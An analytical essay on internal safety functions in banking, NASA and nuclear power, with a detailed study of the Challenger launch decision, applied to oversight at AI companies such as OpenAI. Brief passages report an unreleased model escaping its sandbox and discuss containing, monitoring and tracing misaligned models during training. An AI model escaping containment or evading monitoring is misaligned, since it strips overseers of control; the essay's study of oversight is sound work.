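# Internal safety functions in banking, spaceflight and nuclear power as precedents for AI labs

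## What an internal safety function is

An internal safety function is the staff whose job is to find and challenge the risks that the rest of their organization takes. A bank employs risk managers who question the size of a loan or a trading position. A nuclear operator employs assessors who inspect the work of the people running the reactor. At NASA, some engineering, safety and health officials report outside the program whose spacecraft they review. Companies that develop advanced AI have similar staff, who judge whether a new model is too dangerous to train further, use or sell.

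Internal safety staff are in an awkward position because they question the decisions of the organization that pays them, promotes them and can dismiss them. Banking, spaceflight and nuclear power have employed such staff for decades. Some changed a decision, while others were bypassed, overruled or fired by managers. Anyone setting up a safety function at an AI company, or thinking of joining one, can learn a good deal from their experiences.

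### The line, the board and the regulator

The line is the managers and staff who build, operate or sell, and who own the risks of doing so. Owning a risk means being accountable for it. For example, the manager of a reactor has to keep it within its limits and takes the blame if it exceeds them. At an AI company, the line is the researchers who train a model and the managers who turn it into a product.

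A check on line staff is useful even when they are careful. They usually know the system best, and they do most of the practical safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is doing line work, whatever their job title. But line staff also have a stake in the results. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) notes that the people who develop a model often also test it for dangerous abilities during training, and that their interest in a quick release may lead them, knowingly or not, to play down an alarming result.

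The board of directors oversees both the line and the safety function. It is well placed to act on a danger because it decides how much risk the organization will accept and can replace the chief executive. But most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them, so they are badly placed to notice a danger themselves. Safety staff work close to the danger every day but can do little about it without someone else's agreement.

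A government regulator is outside the organization and gets its power from the law. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site license. Plant managers can't fire a regulator's inspectors, but inspectors see less of the plant than the people who work there, so regulators rely on internal staff. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a good-practice guide for the British nuclear industry, says that regulators can check less of the detail when they trust a plant's internal assessors, but otherwise examine the plant more closely and may take longer to grant permits.

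### The three lines model

Most large companies divide this work according to the three lines model. Line managers handle risk, a second group oversees how they do so, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. "Internal audit" here means a standing department that is independent of management, not any audit a company carries out on itself. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in which 75 percent said their organization followed the model. The survey left out people who had never heard of the model.

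The model's origin is unclear. Schuett dates its first explicit mention to 2003 and says it became very popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. In 2020, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association, dropped the word "defense" from the older name, "three lines of defense".

The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* places both the first and second lines within management. A chief risk officer, the executive responsible for measuring and limiting risk across a whole bank, can gain some independence by reporting directly to the board but is still a manager. Internal audit is outside management, and the board's audit committee oversees the hiring, firing and pay of the auditors. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, and the head of internal audit tells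 the board how reliable that report is.

| | Bank | NASA | Nuclear plant | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line: takes and owns the risk | Lending and trading desks | Program and project managers | Operations and maintenance managers | Research and product leads |
| Second line: supports, monitors, challenges | Chief risk officer, compliance staff | Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health | Safety and compliance specialists | Risk or preparedness team, safety advisory group |
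| Third line: checks the other two | Internal audit | Office of Inspector General | Independent oversight, internal audit | Internal audit, where the company has one |

NASA fits least well because it has no board, and its inspector general reports to the agency's head and to Congress. Independent oversight, the nuclear industry's term for internal assessment by people outside the operating line, belongs between the second-line and audit rows. Its staff review the work of other safety specialists, much as auditors would, but managers may also ask them whether they support a particular restart or modification, which is closer to second-line work.

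The AI column lists roles because the teams that fill them keep changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. A company with many safety researchers may wrongly assume that it has a second line. Schuett advised against giving that role to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because in practice they rarely think of risk management as their responsibility.

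Schuett found no good study of whether the model lowers risk. The available evidence concerns only internal audit. In one survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though this finding concerns perceptions rather than actual risk. The IIA cites a 2020 study by fraud examiners in which the median fraud loss was half as large in organizations with internal audit as in those without. But organizations with internal audit probably differ in other ways too, and the IIA is not a neutral source.

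The criticisms of the three-lines model are more specific than the evidence. Second-line staff may be too close to the people making the money, or know too little to challenge them. They may also not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checkers can make everyone feel safe while no one takes charge. These problems don't invalidate the model, but they mean that an organization chart with three lines is very weak evidence of safety.

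### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

The chart also leaves open what the safety staff can actually do when they disagree. Their powers form a rough scale.

The most basic power is the power to be informed. British nuclear assessors exercise it by sitting in on ordinary operating meetings and reading logs and management reports, which the industry calls routine surveillance. Every other power depends on this one, because people cannot object to a plan they don't know about.

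The next power is the power to advise, which means giving an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

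To concur is to state formally that one supports a decision. Some nuclear operators require this before they restart a plant after an outage. An assessor examines the case for restarting and reports whether the evidence supports it. The manager must consider the findings but still makes the decision and answers for it. Concurrence differs from advice in practice because the procedure requires the statement before the restart, so a manager who goes ahead without the assessor's support does so on the record.

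A function with the power to hold, also called stop authority, can halt an activity until someone resolves its objection. Nuclear operators build "hold points" into major modifications, which are marked steps where work stops until the responsible person clears it to resume. If that person belongs to the safety function, the function can hold the work. (The Safety Directors Forum lists clearing hold points as one use of concurrence, so the distinction between concurring and holding is less clear in practice than on the scale.) Work at a hold point waits if the responsible person says nothing, whereas it would continue if an adviser said nothing.

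A veto is a final refusal. A bank's credit officers have a veto over loans above a certain size if the bank's rules stop even the most senior banker from making one they have refused. A hold, by contrast, can be overruled by a more senior person who has heard the objection.

There are reasons not to give a safety function as much power as possible. The IIA argues that staff who set limits and make decisions about risk can no longer give an independent opinion of them. The Safety Directors Forum takes the same view of nuclear assessors: they may advise but must not become part of the process, and anyone who recently helped make a decision should leave its review to a colleague. A veto may also tempt line staff to stop worrying about safety because they expect someone else to catch problems. But advice is easiest to ignore when people gain by ignoring it. For irreversible decisions, the power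 to put them on hold seems a reasonable compromise, because it forces a hearing and still leaves one accountable person to decide.

### Effective or ceremonial

A safety function is effective if it learns of a danger in time and its objection can change the decision. It is ceremonial if decisions would be the same without it.

A function's formal power does not settle which of these it is. A veto is useless if the staff who hold it learn of the danger only after the launch. An adviser whom the chief executive trusts may stop more bad decisions than a committee that has never dared to use its power to halt work. The same team might also have real influence over product releases but none over research.

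The history of particular decisions is better evidence of a safety function's effectiveness than the number of objections it raises, because the test is what would have happened without it. That history should show when the safety staff first heard of a problem, what they told the manager, and whether the plan then changed. A function that never objects may be inattentive, or it may be so good that line managers fix their proposals before submitting them. The Safety Directors Forum also counts looking as a benefit in itself, since the people in charge of an area take it more seriously when assessors come to see it. An effective safety function can still make mistakes, because its staff can win an argument in which they were wrong.

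A clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe, and weaker evidence that its safety staff are effective. Suppose each flight of a spacecraft has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. NASA's space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster of 1986. The shuttle fleet suffered two disasters in 135 flights in all, and at that rate the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70 percent. For a shuttle roughly fifteen times safer, with one disaster in 1,000 flights, the chance is about 98 percent. The 24 safe flights were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with the much safer vehicle as with the real one, which makes them very weak evidence of which one NASA had.

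The Safety Directors Forum warns that good past performance at a site does not guarantee good performance later. Yet most of its own signs of a healthy oversight function, such as fewer errors and fewer findings by regulators, measure how well the plant is run rather than how well the assessors work. A well-run plant would score well on them even if its assessors did nothing. Nor do years without an accident show that the safety staff are unnecessary, because their work may have prevented accidents.

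### Three precedents and three decisions

Spaceflight is the precedent for a single scheduled decision, such as whether to launch. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against flying in the cold. Managers went ahead anyway, and seven astronauts died. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and afterwards gave engineering and safety officials outside each program a formal say.

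In banking, by contrast, the danger builds up loan by loan, and there is no single moment, such as a launch, at which to object. Lehman Brothers sidelined its chief risk officer, and HBOS, a large British lender, dismissed its head of regulatory risk. Both banks failed in 2008. There are also many banks, and they publish their accounts, so economists can test whether those with stronger risk officers take less risk.

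Nuclear operators have the most detailed written rules for the internal safety function. The rules cover what safety staff may inspect, whom they answer to and where they can take an objection that a manager rejects. However, serious nuclear accidents are so rare that it is hard to show that these rules work.

The precedents are relevant to three decisions at an AI company: whether to continue a training run, whether to let staff use a model, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards in nearly the same way, into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

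AI companies sometimes stop training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI describes meeting that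 standard as an aspiration for now.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the same general standard to internal use and release. The company may approve a model for further development and internal use, or deploy it, if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must write down why the risk is acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

The three decisions receive different amounts of outside scrutiny. Once a company releases a model, customers, academics and competitors try it, and some of them publish what they find. During training and internal use, very few people outside the company can see the model, and the company's safety staff may be the only ones in a position to object.

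## Setting the burden of proof: the Challenger launch decision

Safety staff and line managers often disagree when nobody can prove who is right. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that side loses if it can't make its case. In spaceflight, the burden normally falls on those who want to launch. Before each shuttle flight, contractors had to certify in writing that their part of the vehicle was ready, and NASA held a series of reviews to check.

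On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA and one of its contractors reversed this rule, apparently without meaning to. The evidence hardly changed that evening, but the contractor went from advising against the launch to recommending it.

### The joint and its O-rings

Morton Thiokol built each of the shuttle's two booster rockets from stacked segments. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) compares this to stacking several bottomless coffee cups on a whole one to make a tall cup, which leaks wherever two cups meet. Thiokol sealed each joint with two O-rings, thin loops of a rubber-like material, one behind the other. At ignition, hot gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch pushed the joint slightly open, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If the first ring was slow, gas could get past it (blow-by) and reach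 the second. If both failed, the gas would burn through the side of the rocket. In 1982, NASA decided it could not count on the second ring as a backup and listed the joint among the parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle.

The coldest launch before Challenger was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F by Thiokol's calculation. Gas got past the first ring in two joints and burned the grease behind it black. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, suspected that the cold had stiffened the rings. His colleague Arnold Thompson tested the idea by squeezing an O-ring between two plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But Thiokol had also fired four full-size motors on the ground at 47°F to 50°F, and their seals had held, so the engineers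 had good reason to worry about cold but could not prove that it was dangerous.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The participants later described the evening to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission. That afternoon, forecasters expected about 26°F at the Florida launch pad for the planned launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met and agreed that this temperature was far outside their experience. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, wanted an engineering decision rather than a program management one, so he told them to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering.

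In a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol raised the problem with the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. He suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into, and he did not warn Aldrich.

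The main call began at 8:45 p.m. *The Challenger launch decision*, a TU Delft role-play for students, counts 34 participants at three sites. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff. Boisjoly explained why a cold O-ring would seal late. NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern. He said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Lund then gave Thiokol's conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

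NASA officials disputed Thiokol's proposed temperature limit. One participant pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, argued that the data were inconclusive and did not change NASA's existing reasons for thinking the joint safe to fly. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that under such a rule the shuttle might have to wait until April. (Mulloy later confirmed the gist of the April remark but could not remember when he made it, and he may not have said it over the teleconference line.) George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not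 launch against the contractor's advice.

By about 10:30 p.m. the engineers' objections had prevailed, and Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, had told NASA that he could not recommend launching. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The private caucus lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the executives and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease on the table. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* that Mason quietly asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives, including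 Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

They did have technical reasons. In earlier tests, O-rings had sealed even after Thiokol cut pieces out of them, which suggested that a ring could survive about three times the worst erosion seen so far. They also expected the second ring to be in position to seal if the first failed. But the tests were of damaged rings, whereas Boisjoly feared that a ring would be too stiff to seal in time. The second reason relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on.

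At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was so upset that he did not remember the question. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

McDonald, who was with the NASA managers in Florida, kept arguing against the launch. As he understood it, Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures of 40°F and above, so he did not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that, whatever it thought of the 53°F limit. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The NASA managers told him that this was not his concern and that they would pass on his comments as advice.

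Around midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the more important concern about the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the matter belonged at his level and that he and Thiokol had resolved it. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some Thiokol staff had been worried about the cold, and they showed him the signed fax. At 9 a.m. the launch managers met and discussed ice on the pad. Aldrich testified that he had never heard of Thiokol's objection, as did the launch director and the head of NASA's spaceflight office. None of the three had known that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row.

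Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

### How the burden moved

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly when it dealt with Marshall. That evening, he said, its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. He realized only several days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who had described the same reversal.

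The engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had not failed. A conclusion that all of them would fail would therefore have been wrong. The engineers were right about a much weaker claim, that the launch was too dangerous.

Not everyone agreed that the burden of proof had moved. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, said the call felt to him like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues answer that the flight plainly carried extra risk, if only because it was below the 40°F limit, so the NASA managers could have thought it ready only by presuming it would succeed unless the engineers proved it would fail. Their answer seems right because it fits the testimony of Lund, who had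 no reason to invent a story that made him look weak.

Suppose the evidence is compatible with any risk between a low figure *L* and a high figure *H*, and the organization accepts risks up to *A*. If those who want to launch bear the burden of proof, they may go ahead only when *H* is below *A*. If those who want to wait bear it, they can stop the launch only when *L* is above *A*. With plenty of data, *L* and *H* are close together and the two rules usually give the same answer. When the data are so thin that *L* is below *A* and *H* is above it, neither side can prove its case, and the decision depends only on who bears the burden.

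Moving the burden of proof also changes who benefits from missing evidence. Under the normal rule, Thiokol and NASA would have needed the tests that Boisjoly had been requesting before they could launch in the cold. Because the rule was reversed, the lack of those tests made it easier to justify launching.

The normal rule has a drawback too. Nobody can prove that a rocket is perfectly safe, and an organization that demanded such proof would never fly. Mulloy's complaint about April was fair in this respect, because 53°F was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and the ground tests had gone a few degrees lower. A burden of proof therefore needs a standard of proof, meaning an agreement on how much evidence is enough. NASA had a rough standard in the 40°F limit, and the forecast was well below it.

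### What the earlier flights showed

The engineers could not quantify their concern that night, but statisticians later did. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used 23 earlier flights for which there were data. Each had six primary O-rings in the joints of the kind that failed, and nine of these 138 rings had suffered heat damage or blow-by. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance of damage to one ring and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their model is

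ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12. At 31°F, the temperature at launch, the log-odds of damage are about 1.50, which gives *p* = 0.82. At 60°F they are −1.85, which gives *p* = 0.14.

| Temperature | Chance of damage to one ring | Expected damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
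| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Several shuttles had come home with damaged rings. For a disaster to occur, gas also had to get past the first ring and then the second. Dalal and colleagues accounted for these further steps and estimated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would therefore have cut the risk to the seven crew members by roughly 11 percentage points, which clearly justified a delay by Hardy's own standard.

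The result depends heavily on the flights without ring damage. Seven of the 23 flights had damage, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these had two damaged rings each, and the other five had one each. The same model fitted to these seven flights alone gives an almost flat line, with about a 21 percent chance of damage per ring at any temperature, including 31°F. Anyone looking only at these flights would therefore conclude that cold made no difference.

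The other 16 flights all took off at 66°F or above. That means that all four flights below 66°F had damage, against three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 percent. (There are 35 ways to pick four flights from the seven damaged ones, and 8,855 ways to pick four from all 23.)

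The estimate for 31°F is still uncertain. No shuttle had launched within 20 degrees of that temperature, and the statisticians, working after the accident, knew which variable to look at. The model's 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of damage to a single ring at 31°F runs from about 16 percent to 99 percent, which are the *L* and *H* of the burden-of-proof argument. A manager who wanted proof that the rings would fail could have cited the low figure in favor of launching, but one who wanted proof that they would hold could not have approved the launch given the high figure. Even the low figure is more than twice the average for the earlier flights.

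### Why the warning failed

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he noted that the 13 charts they sent to NASA left out most of the launch temperatures and all the flights without damage, and that none clearly compared temperature with damage. He thought nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown NASA one good scatterplot.

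The reply by Robison and colleagues is partly a self-defense, since Boisjoly co-wrote it, but it makes some good points. The engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the earlier flights but did not have them all. Tufte's scatterplot mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and combines every kind of damage into one score, although the engineers mainly feared blow-by, which had been far worse on the cold flight than on the warm one.

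Tufte was right about the statistics, as the regression shows, but his claim that a chart would have stopped the launch is doubtful. The charts Thiokol did send were good enough for Kilminster to advise against launching and for Hardy to say he would not overrule him. They became inadequate only when the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail. A scatterplot would have had a large gap in the data between 53°F and the forecast temperature, so Mulloy could have called it inconclusive too.

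In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked further back and described the normalization of deviance, a gradual process in which people come to accept as normal a result that they would once have treated as a fault. The history of the joint offers a lot of support for this. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers blamed the putty that protected the joint, and the figure became part of the "experience base" by which they judged later damage. Erosion reached 0.068 inches on a flight in 1985, and in another case a ring burned through. Each time, the engineers found a plausible local cause and made a correction, and the flights went on. When a shuttle came back with erosion at three joints in January 1986, they considered it within their experience. Aldrich told the commission that the booster project did not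 class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted him to it.

This explains how Mulloy could count 24 flights with a troubled joint as 24 successes. It explains less well why the engineers, who had lived with the same history, opposed the launch on the last evening. Still, Vaughan's account implies, uncomfortably for safety staff, that the best time to object was probably 1981 or 1985. Lynch and Kline, in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, draw on her analysis to argue that engineers should learn to notice risk building up in routine work, instead of mainly studying last-minute heroics.

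The Rogers Commission emphasized failed communication. It considered it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would not have, though such testimony is easy to give after a disaster. Lucas knew by 5 a.m. that some Thiokol staff had advised against launching below 53°F, but he did nothing because the people who told him this also said that the matter was closed. If Aldrich had received the same message, he might well have done nothing either.

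The more damaging gap was in what NASA heard from Thiokol. Thiokol muted the line during its caucus, so Marshall's managers received a signed recommendation to launch and no record that the engineers still opposed it. Hardy had taken a remark by McDonald as support for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone objected, but silence counted as agreement. The commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Better communication would not have removed that pressure. A rule that silence means no launch might have helped more, as might a requirement to send the engineers' objections along with the recommendation.

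### Safety cases for AI training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, because they have to write it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying only to a particular context of use. An argument that a booster is safe down to 40°F does not cover a launch at 31°F, and an argument about one AI model may not cover a more capable one.

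OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on September 28, 2026, while its frontier training was paused. The journalist Bu Shuqing summarizes them in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"). A safety case has to cover how the training avoids teaching bad behavior, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.

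A different team member then writes a dissent report, in which they look for holes in the argument and estimate the risk separately. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Thiokol's engineers had no such process. A dissent report attached to Kilminster's fax would have shown Lucas, at least, that the disagreement was unresolved.

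At OpenAI, a run is also supposed to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on that case. This is a sensible answer to normalization of deviance, because managers would have to justify continuing after a surprise instead of gradually coming to treat it as normal.

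Under the guidelines, the leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Auditors should get enough access to check the claims in the safety case. The company should keep tamper-proof records of what its models do in training, testing and internal use, and publish the findings of investigations into serious misbehavior. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

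Tying performance reviews to incidents could backfire, because a manager whose pay suffers from an incident has a reason not to classify it as one. Marshall's failure to log O-ring erosion as an anomaly shows that classification alone can hide a serious problem. Rewarding prompt reporting and penalizing concealment would be safer.

The guidelines also don't set a standard of proof. Bu mentions no level of risk at which a run must stop and no minimum evidence for a passing case. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. Without a standard, three reviewers who want the run to continue can find almost any case persuasive. Two of the three roles that Bu lists belong to research, so much depends on the head of safety. It is unclear whether the chief executive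 could overrule a veto, or how independent whoever writes the dissent report would be. A colleague of the training team who hopes to join its next project would be a poor choice.

NASA already had a formal process that put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, and it followed the steps for Challenger. The contractors certified their hardware, the managers signed, and the readiness reviews produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem. A safety case can fail in the same way if the people writing it leave out problems they have become used to.

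OpenAI said in September that it was putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. According to the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the company fired three safety researchers the following month, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program.

On November 29, OpenAI proposed extending the same burden to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to others. This is similar to the pressure on Thiokol to please its customer. The proposal does not say where the first threshold lies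 or what a company must do to pass it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) points out that it also leaves open who would verify the result.

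## Placing safety staff outside the chain they check: NASA

NASA had safety staff in 1986, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference about the O-rings, and none of them sat on the team that managed the countdown. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote that it realized only after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them.

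### The silent safety program

Many of the safety staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for launch. The Johnson Space Center in Houston, which ran the shuttle program, had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

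At headquarters, NASA's Chief Engineer had overall responsibility for safety and had a staff of 20. One of the 20 spent 25 percent of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance and another spent 10 percent, which together is about a third of one full-time job.

The safety staff had also helped reduce the information they received. Until 1983, offices such as Marshall's booster project had to report all problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the program managers at Johnson. NASA then limited this requirement to problems with hardware that several projects shared or with the physical connections between their parts. Martin Raines, Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, had requested the change, and later said the old rules were not productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. Marshall kept writing monthly lists of open problems,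 but in 1984 and 1985 it sent only one copy to Johnson, to an engineer in flight control. Greater independence would not have prevented this mistake, since a fully independent safety director could have made the same request.

The safety staff also did not analyze the record of O-ring damage, although looking for trends was a standard part of their job. On the first nine flights, NASA found damage in only one joint of the type that later failed. The commission counted erosion or blow-by on more than half the missions from the tenth flight on. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance, said the trend would have been obvious if his staff had assembled the data properly.

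Bunn was probably too hard on his staff. The flight records that Dalal and colleagues used show a milder trend, with damage on one of the first eight flights and on six of the next 15. If the risk had been constant, there would still have been about a 19 percent chance of so few early cases. But anyone who had collected the figures to look for a trend over time could also have compared them with temperature, which would have given Thiokol's engineers the table they needed the night before the launch.

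NASA had let its crew safety panel lapse as well. This group of engineers, project managers and astronauts met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 to look for dangers to shuttle crews. After the panel's chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its work. The commission found that the program had no focal point for flight safety after that.

NASA had declared the shuttle operational after four test flights, and managers apparently assumed that routine flights needed less safety work. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the flight rate rose. The commission thought an effective safety staff could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but Marshall's booster managers already knew about the erosion and had accepted it, so a safety officer who objected would have needed a way to overrule them or appeal to their superiors.

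### Columbia: present but silent

The commission recommended a headquarters safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA opened such an office in July 1986. However, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head never received that authority, and the safety staff at the field centers still depended on the programs for funding. In 1990, government auditors recommended paying these staff from a central budget, but NASA did not do so. In 1999, another review found that the safety organization was still not independent enough.

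On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but program managers turned down their requests and asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, without explaining how to do so. Without the photographs, the engineers could not prove that the wing was damaged. Columbia broke up during its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

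In 2003, safety staff attended the meetings of the engineers assessing the damage, the mission's evaluation staff and the managers in charge. Having them there would have been a real improvement in 1986, but it made no difference this time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

The board blamed the safety staff's silence largely on money and a lack of independent technical resources. Each program decided how much safety work to "buy" from a field center, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to question. The staff also couldn't do detailed analyses of their own, so in a dispute they could either approve the program's work without really checking it or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always knew more.

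The reporting lines were also badly confused. One division chief at Johnson held four safety roles across the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters, which would look like several separate checks on an organization chart. The chief advised the program manager on safety and also ran headquarters' prelaunch review of the program's safety, so part of the job was to assess their own work.

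In 2002, a task force had suggested a stronger safety role. Three parties would each have to certify that a shuttle was ready to fly, and one of them would be an independent safety group, so that group could stop any launch. The Columbia board thought this imperfect but agreed that safety staff needed the power to halt preparations, and to intervene after launch if something went wrong. The power to stop a launch would not have been enough to save Columbia, because the foam hit the wing after liftoff.

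### Technical authority

The Columbia board's main proposal was to move some decisions out of the shuttle program. It recommended a technical authority, a body of engineers funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would write the technical standards the shuttle had to meet, and only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard.

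Control of waivers matters because it puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. An ordinary safety office has to notice a problem and object, but under the board's plan, program managers would have to persuade the technical authority to grant an exception. Mulloy, by contrast, had been able to waive the launch constraint on his own boosters.

By 2003 waivers had become routine. NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or about 77 percent. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Some were surely reasonable, since nobody can redesign every critical part of a spacecraft. But waivers were so common that a new one gave little warning of danger.

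The technical authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, and therefore which problems were investigated. Three months before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam hit another shuttle's booster. Program managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam losses of that kind, and shuttle flights continued.

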